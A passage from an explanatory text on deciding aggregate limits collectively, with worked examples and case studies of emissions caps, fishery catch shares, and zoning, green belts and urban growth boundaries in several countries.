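Insisting on a total can also delay the spending bills that depend on it. The law firm Steptoe, in *The Topline*, described agreement on overall spending as possibly the biggest obstacle to the 2027 bills, because subcommittees could not settle many details without it. A year earlier, the chairman of the House Appropriations Committee, Tom Cole, had favoured moving three of the less contentious bills without an agreed total, as Quigley and Folley reported in *Major spending package on Senate floor next week faces doubts*.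 When legislators cannot agree on a new total, they get the old one by default. While the 2027 bills were pending, a stopgap law kept the government running largely at 2026 levels, according to Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026).

### When the answer can be trusted

A vote on the total is most informative when the total is a single quantity, such as acres of marsh, and voters like a figure less the further it is from their favourite. A similar condition resolves the discursive dilemma. *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) proves that majority judgments are consistent if the members can line up so that, on every question, all who say yes are on one side of all who say no. Anna, Ben and Carla cannot line up this way, but a council whose members differ mainly in how much they value marshes probably could.

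Voters also need to know roughly how the total will be divided. In the town of five voters, three would say "two" if asked how many projects to build, but each has a different pair in mind, and none has agreed to the others' choices.

Voters need to be able to propose other totals and to reject a proposal without causing a disaster. Otherwise, a majority in favour shows only that people prefer the proposal to the alternative someone else picked.

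Finally, the total has to constrain later decisions. A legislator who expects to waive the limit when her own project comes up can vote for a strict total without giving up that project, so her vote is weak evidence of how much she wants the government to spend.

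## Caps with tradable shares in emissions and fisheries

A legislature that has voted for a total still has to divide it. If firms want to emit 200 tons of a pollutant and the limit is 120, some must cut back, but officials rarely know which could do so most cheaply. One solution is to decide the total collectively and let trade determine who uses it. The legislature sets a cap, a fixed upper limit on an aggregate, and issues tradable allowances, each a right to a share of the capped total that its holder may sell.

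### How trade divides a fixed total

Suppose two power companies, A and B, each emit 100 tons a year, and the government caps their combined emissions at 120 tons, so they must cut 80 tons between them. The cost of cutting one more ton, called the marginal cost, rises as a firm cuts more. A's marginal cost is $a after it has cut a tons, and B's is $3b after it has cut b tons, so their total costs are $a²/2 and $3b²/2.

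If each firm has to cut 40 tons, A spends $800 and B spends $2,400, for a total of $3,200. B's last ton cost $120 and A's cost only $40, so it would be cheaper for A to cut more and B to cut less. The cost of meeting the cap is lowest when the firms' marginal costs are equal, which happens when A cuts 60 tons and B cuts 20, for a total of $2,400.

A government could order these cuts if it knew both firms' costs, but trading produces them even if it doesn't. Suppose the government gives each firm 60 allowances, each permitting one ton of emissions, and the firms trade them at $60 each.

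| Firm | Tons cut | Cost of cutting | Allowances | Final cost | Cost without trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | $1,800 | Sells 20 for $1,200 | $600 | $800 |
| B | 20 | $600 | Buys 20 for $1,200 | $1,800 | $2,400 |

A firm will cut its emissions as long as cutting another ton costs less than an allowance. At a price of $50, A would offer only 10 allowances and B would want about 23, so the price would rise. At $60 the two quantities match, and the price equals both firms' marginal cost.

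If the government gave all 120 allowances to A, the firms would still cut 60 and 20 tons, but B would have to pay A $4,800. Schmalensee and Stavins (2012) note in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* that the pattern of cuts generally does not depend on who first receives the allowances, unless certain kinds of transaction costs interfere. Because allowances are worth money to the firms that receive them, politicians can hand them out to win support, and they can do so without weakening the cap or making it more expensive to meet.

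### When a cap works better than a tax

A tax of $60 a ton would have led A and B to make the same cuts. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman argued that a planner needs the same information to set the right price as to set the right quantity, and that with full information the two methods are equivalent. If the planner is wrong about costs, the mistake changes the price of an allowance under a cap and the amount of pollution under a tax.

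Weitzman derived an approximate formula for the advantage of a price over a quantity:

Δ ≈ σ²B″/(2C″²) + σ²/(2C″)

Here Δ is the expected net benefit of using a tax minus that of using a cap. The variance σ² measures how far the true marginal cost tends to be from the planner's estimate. C″ is the rate at which marginal cost rises as firms cut more, and is positive. B″ is the rate at which marginal benefit, the benefit of cutting one more ton, changes as firms cut more. It is negative because further cuts usually do less good. The right-hand side equals σ²(B″ + C″)/(2C″²), so a tax is better if marginal cost rises faster than marginal benefit falls, and a cap is better if marginal benefit falls faster.

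For firms A and B together, marginal cost rises by $0.75 with each ton cut, so C″ is 0.75. Suppose the true marginal cost is equally likely to be $30 higher or $30 lower than the government expects, so σ² is 900. If every ton does $60 of harm regardless of the total, B″ is zero and the tax is better than the cap by $600. Under the tax, the firms cut 40 tons when costs are high and 120 when costs are low, which is ideal in both cases. Under the cap, they cut 80 tons in either case.

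Suppose the benefit of another ton cut is still $60 at 80 tons, but falls by $3 with each further ton. B″ is −3, and the cap is better by $1,800. When costs are high, the ideal cut is 72 tons. The cap produces 80, but the tax produces only 40, which leaves emissions far too high. Weitzman's example of such a case was a river just polluted enough to be unfit for swimming.

A steeper marginal cost curve favours a tax over a cap, but if the curve is very steep, firms will cut almost the same amount under either, and the choice matters little. Uncertainty about benefits does not affect the choice if it is unrelated to uncertainty about costs. Weitzman (2019), in *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions*, extended the rule to several governments whose pollution affects one another. It found that if the governments' uncertainties are independent, each should still compare the slopes of its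 own marginal costs and benefits.

The quotas in Weitzman's 1974 model were not tradable. He found that prices gained an advantage when there were many producers with independent costs, because a uniform price leads the producers with the lowest costs to produce the most. Trade gives a cap the same advantage. But trade treats every unit as interchangeable, and Williams showed in *Prices vs Quantities vs Tradable Quantities* that fixed quotas can be more efficient if the units are not perfect substitutes. For example, a ton of pollution upwind of a city may do much more harm than a ton released over the sea.

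### A sulphur cap that could not be tightened

By the late 1980s, Americans were worried that sulphur dioxide from coal-fired power plants was causing acid rain that damaged forests and lakes. The Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990 aimed to cut the country's annual emissions by 10 million tons from their 1980 level. From 1995 the law limited emissions from the 263 most polluting generating units, and from 2000 it capped emissions from about 3,200 units at 8.95 million tons a year.

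Nobody had credible estimates of what different caps would be worth. Schmalensee and Stavins report that officials chose a cut just short of the point where they believed costs would start to climb steeply, and that it also had to be large enough to satisfy environmental groups and honour a campaign pledge by President George H. W. Bush. Utilities received their allowances free. An auction would have raised government revenue, but the utilities would have fought it.

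Emissions from power plants fell by 36% between 1990 and 2004, from 15.9 million to 10.2 million tons, even though coal-fired generation rose by 25%. They fell to the level of the cap in 2007 and to 5.1 million tons by 2010. Continuous monitoring and a fine of $2,000 for each excess ton kept compliance close to 100%. Estimates of the savings compared with conventional regulation range from 15% to 90%, depending on which conventional rules the researchers assumed as the alternative.

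The programme also cost much less than the government had forecast, but only partly because of trading. Congress had deregulated railway freight in the late 1970s and early 1980s, and the cost of shipping low-sulphur coal from Wyoming and Montana to the Midwest fell by more than half. About one-third of the early reductions in emissions resulted from the cheaper freight and would have happened without the cap. The programme's flexible rules did let utilities take advantage of this coal, whereas a law requiring every plant to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from the exhaust, might not have.

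The cap's main benefit was better health, a benefit that Congress had not considered. Lakes and forests recovered more slowly than scientists had expected, but evidence accumulated during the 1990s that sulphur dioxide also forms fine particles that kill people. Some early studies had predicted that the benefits would roughly equal the costs. Later estimates put the benefits at $59 billion to $116 billion a year and the costs at $0.5 billion to $2 billion, with better health accounting for more than 95% of the benefits.

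This was a strong argument for a lower cap, and regulators could track from allowance prices what further cuts would cost. But the 1990 law did not let the Environmental Protection Agency change the cap in response to new information. In 2005, after a bill to tighten the cap failed in Congress, the agency tried to get the same result by requiring power plants in many eastern states to surrender two additional allowances for every ton they emitted. Allowance prices rose from $273 at the agency's 2004 auction to a peak of more than $1,200 in 2005.

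North Carolina and other plaintiffs sued the Environmental Protection Agency over its Clean Air Interstate Rule, partly because the Clean Air Act requires each state to stop its own pollution from interfering with air quality in other states. Unlimited trading between states could not guarantee this. A federal court struck down the rule on 11 July 2008, and the price of a sulfur dioxide allowance fell from $315 to $115 that day. The agency's replacement rule set a separate limit for each state and allowed little trade between them. Allowances sold for 56 cents each at the 2012 auction.

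This market collapsed because stricter state limits and other rules had made the national cap largely irrelevant, leaving allowances almost worthless. Power plants still faced limits on pollution, but the country lost the cheap way of dividing the total among them, and the allowances that firms had saved for later lost most of their value.

### Europe's carbon market and its surplus

The European Union started its Emissions Trading System for carbon dioxide in 2005. During the first phase, which ran until 2007, each national government proposed how many allowances its own firms should receive, so the cap itself was the sum of many smaller decisions. A generous government helped its own industry and added only a little to the European total, but together the governments issued more allowances than firms needed. When the first emissions figures showed the surplus in spring 2006, the price of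 allowances fell by about half within days. Firms could not carry first-phase allowances into the next phase, so the price was close to zero by the end of 2007. The EU later replaced the national totals with a single cap.

A second surplus built up after the 2008 financial crisis, when factories produced less and needed fewer allowances. The cap was then well above what firms wanted to emit, so it gave them little reason to invest in cleaner equipment.

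The EU responded with the Market Stability Reserve, which since 2019 has withheld allowances from auctions when too many are in circulation and released them when supply is tight. WAM's *EU reinforces stability, predictability of its carbon market* (2026) reports that the EU had permanently cancelled 3.2 billion of the allowances in the reserve by the end of 2024. When a recession or a new wind farm reduces demand, some of the unused allowances may now be cancelled, reducing the total emissions allowed. Previously, other firms could have bought and used all of them.

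Trading has cut emissions by less than the headline figures suggest. The European Environmental Bureau, a network of campaign groups, credits the EU carbon market with cutting emissions in the sectors it covers by around 50% (*Commission caves to industrial laggards, weakening EU carbon market*, 2026). But that is the whole fall since the market began, and subsidies for renewable energy, the recession and changes in fuel prices also contributed to it. *The European Union Emissions Trading System Reduced CO2 Emissions Despite Low Prices* (Bayer and Aklin, 2020) estimated what would have happened without the market, and concluded that it prevented about 1.2 billion tons of emissions between 2008 and 2016, or 3.8% of the total. This modest reduction occurred while allowances were cheap, whereas in July 2026 an allowance cost about €79.

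Weitzman's formula gives some reason to prefer a tax to a cap for carbon dioxide, because the gas accumulates over many decades and the harm from another ton depends very little on how much Europe emits in a particular year. The EU's second trading system, which will cover buildings and road transport from 2028, is a compromise between the two, with a cap that loosens somewhat when allowances become expensive. The Brussels Times' *EU reshapes carbon market rules with stricter controls ahead of 2028 launch* describes a trigger that will release 40 million extra allowances if the price rises above €45 a ton in 2020 prices.

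### The race to fish

A total limit without individual shares can leave people competing wastefully. Suppose regulators let ten boats catch 1,000 tons of fish in total and close the season when the fleet reaches that limit. Each boat catches 10 tons a day, so the season lasts ten days and every boat takes 100 tons. If one owner buys a bigger boat and doubles her daily catch, the season shrinks to about nine days, and she takes 182 tons while the others take 91 each. The others then have to buy bigger boats too. Once they all have, the season lasts five days and everyone takes 100 tons again, but each owner has a larger boat to pay for.

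The limit protects the fish in this example, but the owners still face a social dilemma. In practice the fish may suffer too. *Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?* (Costello, Gaines and Lynham, 2008) argued that owners without secure rights neglect the stock and lobby for ever-larger quotas.

A catch share is a right to a fixed share of a fishery's total allowable catch. In many systems, owners can trade their shares. If the total is 1,000 tons, an owner with a 10% share can take her 100 tons whenever the weather is good or the price is high, and a faster boat does not entitle her to more. *Catch Shares Slow the Race to Fish* (Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith, 2017) matched each of 39 American fisheries that had adopted catch shares with a similar fishery that had not, compared each pair before and after the change, and found strong evidence that catch shares lengthened the season.

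Costello and colleagues looked for an effect of tradable quotas on the collapse of fisheries, using records of 11,135 fisheries from 1950 to 2003. They counted a fishery as collapsed in any year when its catch was below 10% of its highest recorded catch up to that point. By 2003, 121 of the fisheries had tradable individual quotas, and the share of these that had collapsed was about half the share among the rest.

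Governments may have introduced quotas where fish were already doing well. Most of the programmes were in a few places, including Alaska, Iceland, New Zealand and Australia, which may also manage fishing better in other ways. To account for this, Costello and colleagues compared quota fisheries with others in the same ecosystem, or with fisheries for the same genus or species, and compared individual fisheries with their own earlier records.

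In the matched results, quota fisheries had a collapse rate about seven percentage points lower than other fisheries, but this could be because healthier fisheries were chosen for quotas. Each additional year under quotas also reduced the rate by between 0.37 and 0.54 points, roughly cancelling the yearly rise of 0.54 points in other fisheries. This yearly effect is better evidence that quotas help, because starting out healthier would not by itself make the gap grow.

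It is still hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the shares. Tradable quotas divide up a scientifically determined total catch, while the comparison group mixed fisheries that had such a limit with fisheries that did not. A government that introduces quotas may also start enforcing its total properly, and matching by species cannot separate the two changes. This uncertainty matters less for whether to decide the aggregate directly than for which kind of quota to use, because under both explanations the improvement came from a system with a binding limit. The uncertainty does weaken the simulation in which Costello and colleagues extended quotas to every fishery from 1970 and found that only 9% would have collapsed by 2003, compared with about 27% in reality.

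The measure of collapse is also imperfect, because a small catch can mean that regulators have closed a fishery to let it recover. The researchers used catches because nobody had a global database of fish stocks.

Uncertainty about fish stocks also complicates the choice of a cap. Jensen and Vestergaard (2003) discuss a later model by Weitzman in which a tax on landed fish does better than tradable quotas when nobody knows how many young fish the stock will produce. If fish are scarcer than scientists believed, they cost more to catch, so boats paying the tax stop fishing sooner, whereas a quota based on the mistaken estimate allows them to continue.

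### What happens to those without shares

In 1984, Iceland gave its cod boats individual quotas based on each boat's catch in the previous few years. A 1990 law made the quotas freely transferable. Larger companies bought many of them, and some small ports lost much of their right to fish.

A port can lose its fleet without anyone deciding that it should. An owner who sells her quota to a company in another town gets a good price, but the crew, the fish plant and the harbour lose work and receive nothing. If several owners do the same, the port may no longer have enough boats to keep the plant open, which gives the remaining owners another reason to sell. Small decisions like these still determine where the industry survives, even though the national cap sets the country's total catch.

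The first distribution of quotas also excluded people who had not fished during the qualifying period. Two Icelandic fishermen convicted of fishing without quota complained to the United Nations Human Rights Committee. In 2007 the committee found that Iceland had discriminated against them by giving the original quota holders a permanent privilege over fish that are the nation's common property under Icelandic law. In 2009 Iceland opened a summer fishery in which small boats can catch limited amounts without owning quota.

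A government can also limit how many shares one company may hold, or allocate shares to whole communities. Both measures give up some of the savings from trade. In *Is the Price System or Rationing More Effective in Getting a Commodity*, Weitzman (1974) found that a market is better at directing a scarce good to those who need it most when needs differ widely or incomes are fairly equal, while rationing is better when needs are similar or incomes are very unequal. By that standard, trade suits power companies with very different costs of cutting pollution better than it suits a struggling port bidding against a large fishing company.

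Free allocation helped make all three kinds of cap acceptable. American utilities received sulphur allowances, established boat owners received quotas, and European manufacturers still receive many of their carbon allowances free. The EU bases free allocation on the average emissions intensity of the cleanest 10% of plants making each product, so a dirtier plant has to buy the rest of the allowances it needs, according to SteelOrbis' *Iron and steel among main drivers of lower industrial emissions in 2025*. This rewards efficiency more than a rule based on past emissions would, but new firms and the public still get less than they would from an auction that funded lower taxes.

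### Who can change the total

A cap works only if officials can count what it limits, such as tons leaving a chimney or fish landed at a dock. Weitzman noted that polluted water seeping from an open-pit mine is almost impossible to measure, so a government would do better to require particular equipment. To cap computing power or robots, officials would likewise need a way to count them.

Even a well-measured cap can be too loose, too strict or out of date, so somebody must be able to change it. Regulators could not tighten the sulphur cap when they learned that the pollution was deadlier than Congress had thought. Europe's cap is easier to revise, and in 2026 most of the pressure was to loosen it. Under current rules, the cap falls by a fixed amount each year and would reach zero around 2040, according to Mondaq's *EU ETS Review*. In July the European Commission proposed slowing the annual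 reduction from 4.3% to 3.7% starting in 2031 and to 1.7% starting in 2036, according to Reuters' *EU Softens Carbon Market to Ease Pressure on Industry* (2026). It also proposed giving sectors such as steel and cement free allowances until 2038, four years longer than planned.

Italy, Poland and many manufacturers had argued that the existing rules made European industry less competitive. Spain warned that loosening them would punish firms that had already spent money to cut emissions. In September, five member states pressed for further relief, according to Euronews' *Five EU states push Brussels to ease carbon costs for industry* (2026).

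The reserve gives politicians a less visible way to change how much Europe eventually emits, since few voters are likely to follow changes to its rules. Under the existing rules, the EU cancels any allowances in the reserve above 400 million. The Commission wanted to stop the cancellations, but the European Parliament voted by 367 to 240 to continue them above a threshold of 650 million, according to *EU lawmakers split over carbon market reform as allowance rules face overhaul* in The Brussels Times. National governments wanted to suspend them until the end of 2030 and then set the threshold at 800 million. Kefeli (2026), in *EU agrees to raise ETS market stability reserve allowance threshold*, reported a provisional agreement in October on 700 million. The Commission's July plan would also halve the rate at which the reserve absorbs surplus allowances, from 24% to 12%, according to van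 Thuyne (2026), in *The Revision Of The EU Emissions Trading System*.

Fishing boat owners with catch shares have a better reason to defend a strict limit than firms under an emissions cap. If a smaller catch this year lets the stock grow, a 10% share will be worth more later. A steelmaker gets no such return from cutting its own emissions, because everyone benefits from a stable climate whether or not they cut theirs. It may profit from a high carbon price if it has spare allowances to sell, but a firm that has to buy allowances will usually prefer a looser cap.

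mitk.am's *EU countries approach carbon market overhaul before Christmas* (2026) reported that Peter Liese, the German conservative leading the Parliament's work on the reform, believed the system would be destroyed if it did not change. At the end of November, governments were considering a compromise that left the most disputed question, when industry must reach net zero, to a meeting of environment ministers beginning on 11 December. They and the Parliament hoped to agree on a final law in early 2027.

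## Zoning, green belts and urban growth boundaries

Laws that limit a city's growth usually specify where people may build without fixing the number of homes, because a home's effect on the city depends on its location. A house beside a railway station affects a city very differently from one five miles out among farms, whereas a cap on sulphur treats every ton alike.

Zoning divides a town into districts and sets the uses and density of building allowed in each. One district might permit only detached houses, and another shops with flats above them. A green belt is a ring of land around a city that planners intend to keep open permanently. An urban growth boundary is a line around a city beyond which the law restricts urban development. Officials periodically redraw it to make room for more people, so it controls the order in which a city uses land more than the total amount it uses.

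### What a single sale cannot settle

A hypothetical town is surrounded by 50 farms. Buyers will pay $20,000 extra for a house that overlooks open fields, so a developer buys the nearest farm and builds 100 houses on it. Those houses lose their view when another developer builds on the farm behind them. Once all 50 farms have been built on, thousands of families have paid for a view, but only those on the outer edge still have one. An official who considered the farms one at a time could reasonably have approved every development, because 100 houses hardly change a town.

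Each sale also affects the farmers who remain. When houses encroach on farmland, conflicts between farmers and their new neighbours can start a cycle that takes more land out of farming, according to the Oregon Department of Land Conservation and Development's *2022-2023 Farm & Forest Report*. The last farmer to sell may have wanted to stay, much as some of Ithaca's travellers switched to driving only after the train service had got worse.

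A boundary lets a town decide how much countryside to keep before anyone sells it. It also lets the town plan sewers and bus routes for a known area. But people need houses, so deciding where a town ends is also a decision about housing, whether or not voters think of it that way.

### Oregon's farmland and Portland's boundary

The Willamette Valley in western Oregon lost half a million acres of prime farmland between 1955 and 1970, a state land-use specialist said in a talk published by Whole Community News (2025). The legislature responded in 1973 with Senate Bill 100. Under the resulting programme, cities drew growth boundaries and counties zoned farm and forest land for those uses. Local governments had fully implemented the programme by the mid-1980s, according to a staff report for the Oregon Board of Forestry (2025).

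A government study summarised by Cascade Business News found that 99% of Oregon's non-federal land in farm, forest or range use in 1984 was still in those uses in 2014. That figure overstates the law's effect, because much of Oregon is remote land that nobody wanted to build on. The slowdown in losses is better evidence. The Oregon Department of Forestry's *Land Use Change on Non-Federal Land in Oregon and Washington* counted 615,000 acres that left these uses between 1974 and 2009. State figures put the loss from 1984 to 2014 at about 354,000 acres, so at least 261,000 acres were lost in the first ten years. The rate fell from at least 26,000 acres a year to about 12,000. Something else might have slowed building, but Oregon also develops much less of this land than its neighbours, according to Oregon State University's *Oregon develops far less forest and agricultural land than its neighbors*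 (2023).

Jefferson Public Radio (2024) reported a far worse federal count, a loss of more than 660,000 acres of Oregon farmland in five years. However, the federal census counts land that people farm, so a field can drop out of it even if nobody builds there. *Debate persists about Oregon farmland loss* (Central Oregonian, 2025) reports that experts on both sides agree these figures do not measure conversion accurately, though developers think they are too high and conservationists too low.

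Metro, a regional government that local voters created in 1979, manages Portland's boundary and covers the urban parts of three counties. The boundary first enclosed 227,415 acres. Metro's *Urban growth boundary expansion history* (2025) lists additions totaling about 38,000 acres by 2023, an increase of 17% before subtracting land that Metro removed. By the early 2000s, the metropolitan population had already grown by 700,000, according to *Portland's Urban Growth Boundary*. From 1998 to 2014, builders put 93% of the region's new housing inside the original boundary.

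The Portland urban area had about 3,000 people per square mile in the 1990 census and 3,500 in the 2010 census, although these figures include suburbs across the river in Washington, where Metro has no authority. The boundary probably contributed to the increase, but other influences can matter more. The Los Angeles urban area had no such boundary and was about twice as dense as Portland's in 2010.

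Critics of the boundary argue that it makes land scarce and houses expensive. Land just inside the line sells for much more than land just outside, but that gap is a poor measure of the cost to builders. Suppose land on both sides would have been worth $100,000 an acre without the boundary. If the boundary raises the price inside to $110,000 and cuts the price outside to $10,000, the gap is $100,000, but builders pay only $10,000 more an acre. *Growth Management and Housing Prices* (Phillips and Goodstein, 2000) estimated that the boundary had added less than $10,000 to the price of a typical Portland house. *The Effects of Portland's Urban Growth Boundary on Housing Prices* (Jun, 2006) found no significant effect. Both studies are old, and a boundary can have a larger effect as the land inside fills up.

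Oregon tries to prevent a shortage by requiring each boundary to contain enough land for 20 years of growth, as The Oregon Encyclopedia explains. If a forecast by Metro, the Portland area's regional government, shows too little, Metro has to find more capacity. But land inside the boundary does not always get developed into housing. Metro used to have to expand onto the poorest farmland first, which often meant hills and ravines where roads and pipes were extremely expensive. That rule led to a huge expansion around Damascus in 2002, but by 2024 the area had seen only limited rural development, according to Metro (2024).

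### England's green belts and the "grey belt"

Green belts covered 1,633,220 hectares of England in March 2025, about 12.5% of its land, according to the housing ministry's release *Local authority green belt*. The total in 2013–14 was 1,638,610 hectares, according to *Local authority green belt statistics for England*. The area fell by about 0.3% over those eleven years, although revisions to the figures make the comparison rough.

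The belts exist to control the shape of towns, and their land need not be beautiful or rich in wildlife. Their five purposes are to check sprawl, stop neighbouring towns from merging, protect the countryside from encroachment, preserve the setting of historic towns and encourage builders to reuse urban land. Churchill, who works for a property consultancy and favours releasing some of the land, pointed out in *Do we need to rethink the purpose of the green belt?* that only 21% of it has an environmental designation. Land without one can still keep two towns apart.

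Hilber and Vermeulen (2016), in *The Impact of Supply Constraints on House Prices in England*, estimated that a house in an average local authority would have cost about 35% less in 2008 without planning restrictions. That estimate covers the whole planning system, not just green belts. Koster (2024) studied green belts specifically in *The Welfare Effects of Greenbelt Policy* and found that they strongly reduce the supply of housing but also make nearby places more pleasant. Both effects raise prices, but only the second gives buyers a benefit in return.

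In December 2024, the government opened part of the green belt to housing by defining a "grey belt" within it. This is land that does not "strongly contribute" to checking sprawl, keeping towns apart or preserving the setting of historic towns. The definition covers much more than the disused car parks Keir Starmer had spoken of. Brown's *Welcome to the grey belt* describes a visit to an ordinary 25-hectare field in Hertfordshire where councillors had approved 550 homes. Builders still have to show a need for the homes, choose a sustainable location and meet "golden rules" on affordable housing, infrastructure and green space.

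The definition invites the piecemeal judgment that a green belt is supposed to prevent. If ten fields separate two towns, an inspector who considers one field may conclude that it does not contribute strongly to keeping the towns apart, because nine others would remain. Repeating that judgment for each field can allow development that joins the towns. The 2024 policy also forbids schemes that would fundamentally undermine the remaining green belt across a council's area, but building on a single field will seldom do that.

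*Green light for grey belt* (Jowett, 2026) reports that inspectors have allowed almost four in five appeals over homes on grey belt land since the change. Developers choose which refusals to appeal, so this does not mean that four in five grey belt sites would get permission. A House of Lords committee expected the policy's overall impact to be marginal at best, while a planning barrister told Brown that the change had been "seismic".

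Whether the limit is holding depends on how much open land remains inside the green belt. The official green belt area cannot settle this disagreement, because grey belt land stays in the green belt when someone builds on it, unless a council also redraws the boundary. That area fell by only 660 hectares in 2024–25, according to MHCLG's *Local authority Green Belt statistics*.

### Seoul releases part of its green belt

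South Korea began drawing green belts around Seoul and other cities in 1971, and they eventually covered about 5,400 square kilometres. Later governments abolished the belts around smaller cities and trimmed others, leaving about 3,800. Seoul kept growing despite its belt. From 1989 the government built new towns such as Bundang and Ilsan beyond it, and many of their residents commuted through the belt to work.

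Kim Yuri's *Complete Preservation, Must Protect* reported that in 2020 Seoul's city government called the green belt its "last stronghold" and refused to release any of it. By August 2024, the mayor, Oh Se-hoon, was calling a partial release unavoidable because of falling births and the cost of housing for young people. That November, the national government announced that it would release 6.89 million square metres in Seoul and the surrounding province of Gyeonggi for 50,000 homes, according to Daum News' *Four 'green belts' to released in four areas to supply 50,000 units*. It was the first large release for housing in Seoul in 12 years.

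The first of these homes should go on sale in 2029. Asia Business Daily's *Greenbelt Release Takes 10 Years Until Construction... No Immediate Supply Effect* reports that the wait is usually longer. A government that releases land because homes are expensive today is therefore making a permanent change whose benefits may come after the housing market has changed.

The state set the limit and later relaxed it through explicit decisions about large sites, so small private decisions do not explain most of this history. *The construction state unbound* (2026), a study of struggles over the belt, gives a key role to a state committed to building more housing.

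City and national officials have also disagreed about who should give up land. In August 2026, the land minister said further green belt housing, part of a plan for 73,000 homes, would be built in Gyeonggi, not Seoul, according to The Korea Times' *Land minister says additional greenbelt housing supply to be limited to Gyeonggi* (2026). Seoul's city government offered to consider releasing some damaged green belt if the national government dropped its plan for housing in Yongsan Park.

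### When every town sets its own limit

Ten towns share a housing market, and each is deciding whether to allow 1,000 more homes. Each town's new homes would cost its own residents $3 million in crowded roads and schools, but would bring cheaper housing and easier hiring worth $1 million to the residents of each of the ten towns. A council that considers only its own residents refuses, because the $3 million cost exceeds their $1 million gain. If all ten refuse, each town gives up gains of $10 million to avoid a cost of $3 million.

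Each council in this example has made an aggregate decision for its own town, perhaps by holding hearings and voting on a plan that binds every landowner. Within the region, however, each plan is only one of ten small decisions, and nobody has voted on how much housing the region should have.

Some homeowners may be happy with a housing shortage because it can raise the value of their homes, while people who would have moved into the homes a town refused to allow cannot vote there. A regional decision would include more of the people affected, but it would not produce more housing if most of the region's voters were content with high prices.

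Researchers disagree about how much local limits reduce building. In *The Geographic Determinants of Housing Supply*, Saiz (2010) combined maps of water and steep slopes with a survey of local regulations to estimate the elasticity of housing supply in American cities. An elasticity of 2 means that a 1% rise in prices leads to 2% more housing. Cities with strict rules or little flat land had low elasticities, so more demand there should mostly raise prices.

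In *Housing Constraints and Spatial Misallocation* (2019), Hsieh and Moretti estimated that limits on housing in productive cities such as New York and San Francisco lowered American economic growth by 36% between 1964 and 2009, by keeping workers out of places where they would have produced more. The economist Brian Greaney later found that this result did not follow from their model, and that a corrected calculation gave a far smaller effect. It is still plausible that housing limits reduce growth in this way, but the 36% figure is not a safe basis for policy.

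More recently, Louie, Mondragon and Wieland (2025) challenged the elasticities themselves in *Supply Constraints do not Explain House Price and Quantity Growth Across U.S. Cities*. They found that rising incomes predicted the same growth in prices and in the number of homes whether or not a city appeared to have tight constraints. If the constraints mattered as much as economists had thought, tightly constrained cities should have had larger price rises and less building. One difficulty is that housing also affects incomes, because when high housing costs push out poorer residents, a city's average income rises even if demand has not grown.

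### Moving the decision up a level

Comparisons between cities don't settle this question, partly because strict cities differ from lenient ones in many other ways. Auckland provides a more direct test, because its rules changed at a known time. In 2010, New Zealand merged the area's eight councils into one. In 2016, the new council adopted a plan that allowed denser housing on about three-quarters of the city's residential land, a change known as upzoning. Annual permits for new homes rose from about 10,000 in 2016 to more than 20,000 in 2021.

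*The Impact of Upzoning on Housing Construction in Auckland* (Greenaway-McGrevy and Phillips, 2023) estimated that the plan led to permits for almost 22,000 additional homes in five years, about 4% of the city's housing stock. The estimate uses earlier trends to subtract projects that builders may have simply moved from land where the rules stayed the same. Cameron Murray and Tim Helm objected that the trends understated how much people would have built anyway during a boom. The number is therefore uncertain, but much of the growth in building was on the upzoned land, as one would expect if the old rules had limited building there.

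California still leaves zoning to its cities but overrules some of their decisions. The state sets a housing target for each region, and a regional body usually divides it among the cities, each of which must zone enough land for its share. The targets for the current eight-year cycle total about 2.5 million homes. For decades, many cities met their targets only on paper by listing sites where nobody was likely to build, a problem similar to Portland's with Damascus. The state now reviews these plans more strictly, and if a city lacks a valid one, developers can propose some projects that break its zoning, provided they include affordable homes.

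Other Californian laws change what an owner may build without setting a total. Since 2016, the state has made it much easier to add small second homes to residential plots, and annual permits for them rose from fewer than 2,000 in 2016 to more than 20,000 in 2022. A 2021 law that let owners split plots and build duplexes drew few applications in its first year, partly because cities could still impose conditions that made projects impractical. A law signed in 2025 allows buildings of up to nine storeys beside some busy stations.

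England is moving in the same direction. After the government abolished regional plans in 2011, boroughs set green belt boundaries, according to the Greater London Authority's *London's Green Belt* (2026). A national policy from August 2026 supports housing within walking distance of well-connected stations, including on green belt land. The housing should generally have at least 35 homes per hectare, according to Mondaq's *The August 2026 NPPF* (2026). In December, the housing ministry confirmed 34 areas that must plan for homes and infrastructure across council boundaries.

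The best government to make such a decision is one that covers roughly the area where most of the harms and benefits fall, which for housing is often the area within commuting distance. Even Metro is too small by this standard, because people priced out of Portland can move across the river to Washington State. But a higher level of government knows less about each street, and critics of planned cities such as Jane Jacobs and James Scott doubted that planners knew enough even about one city.

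### How exceptions wear down a limit

A variance is permission to depart from a zoning rule on one plot, typically on the grounds that the rule would cause the owner unusual hardship. Dukeminier and Stapleton (1962), in *The Zoning Board of Adjustment*, found that the board in Lexington, Kentucky, often granted variances without the hardship that the law required. The applicant attends the hearing and has much at stake, while the harm from one more exception is slight and spread across a neighbourhood. If a board exempts five plots a year in a district of 100, half the district could be exempt in a decade without anyone voting to change the rule.

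Small additions can wear away a growth boundary too, but Portland's has moved mainly through large, explicit decisions, which voters can at least notice and dispute. Metro lists additions in 34 separate years. In 17 of those years it added fewer than 100 acres, and together these came to only about 650 acres, less than 2% of the total. Half of all the land ever added came from the 2002 expansion.

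The cycle of regional forecasts helps explain this. Metro considers land for the whole region together, so a developer who wants one farm inside the line has to compete with other sites and show that the region needs the land. England's new regional strategies will have a similar cycle. They must look 25 years ahead, and authorities must begin a replacement within seven years, according to Freeths' *From Consultation To Publication*. Overly frequent reviews would encourage landowners to hold out for the next one. If a limit has no scheduled review, exceptions are the only way to respond to growth.

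Seoul's offer to release only green belt land that people have already damaged protects the best land, but it gives the owner of an intact field a reason to let it deteriorate. Judging each site by its condition on a fixed past date could remove this incentive.

Metro has also used limits that do not require judging each site separately. Around 2010, Metro and the three counties designated about 270,000 acres as rural reserves, into which the boundary cannot expand for 50 years. In 2023, when Tigard wanted nearly 500 acres for housing, Metro brought the land inside the boundary and removed a similar amount elsewhere.

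## Reviewing a whole programme or a whole technology

Before Metro moves Portland's growth boundary, it forecasts how much land the whole region will need. Most small decisions come with no such forecast. An official who approves a power plant usually has a study of that site but no information about the other plants developers want to build nearby.

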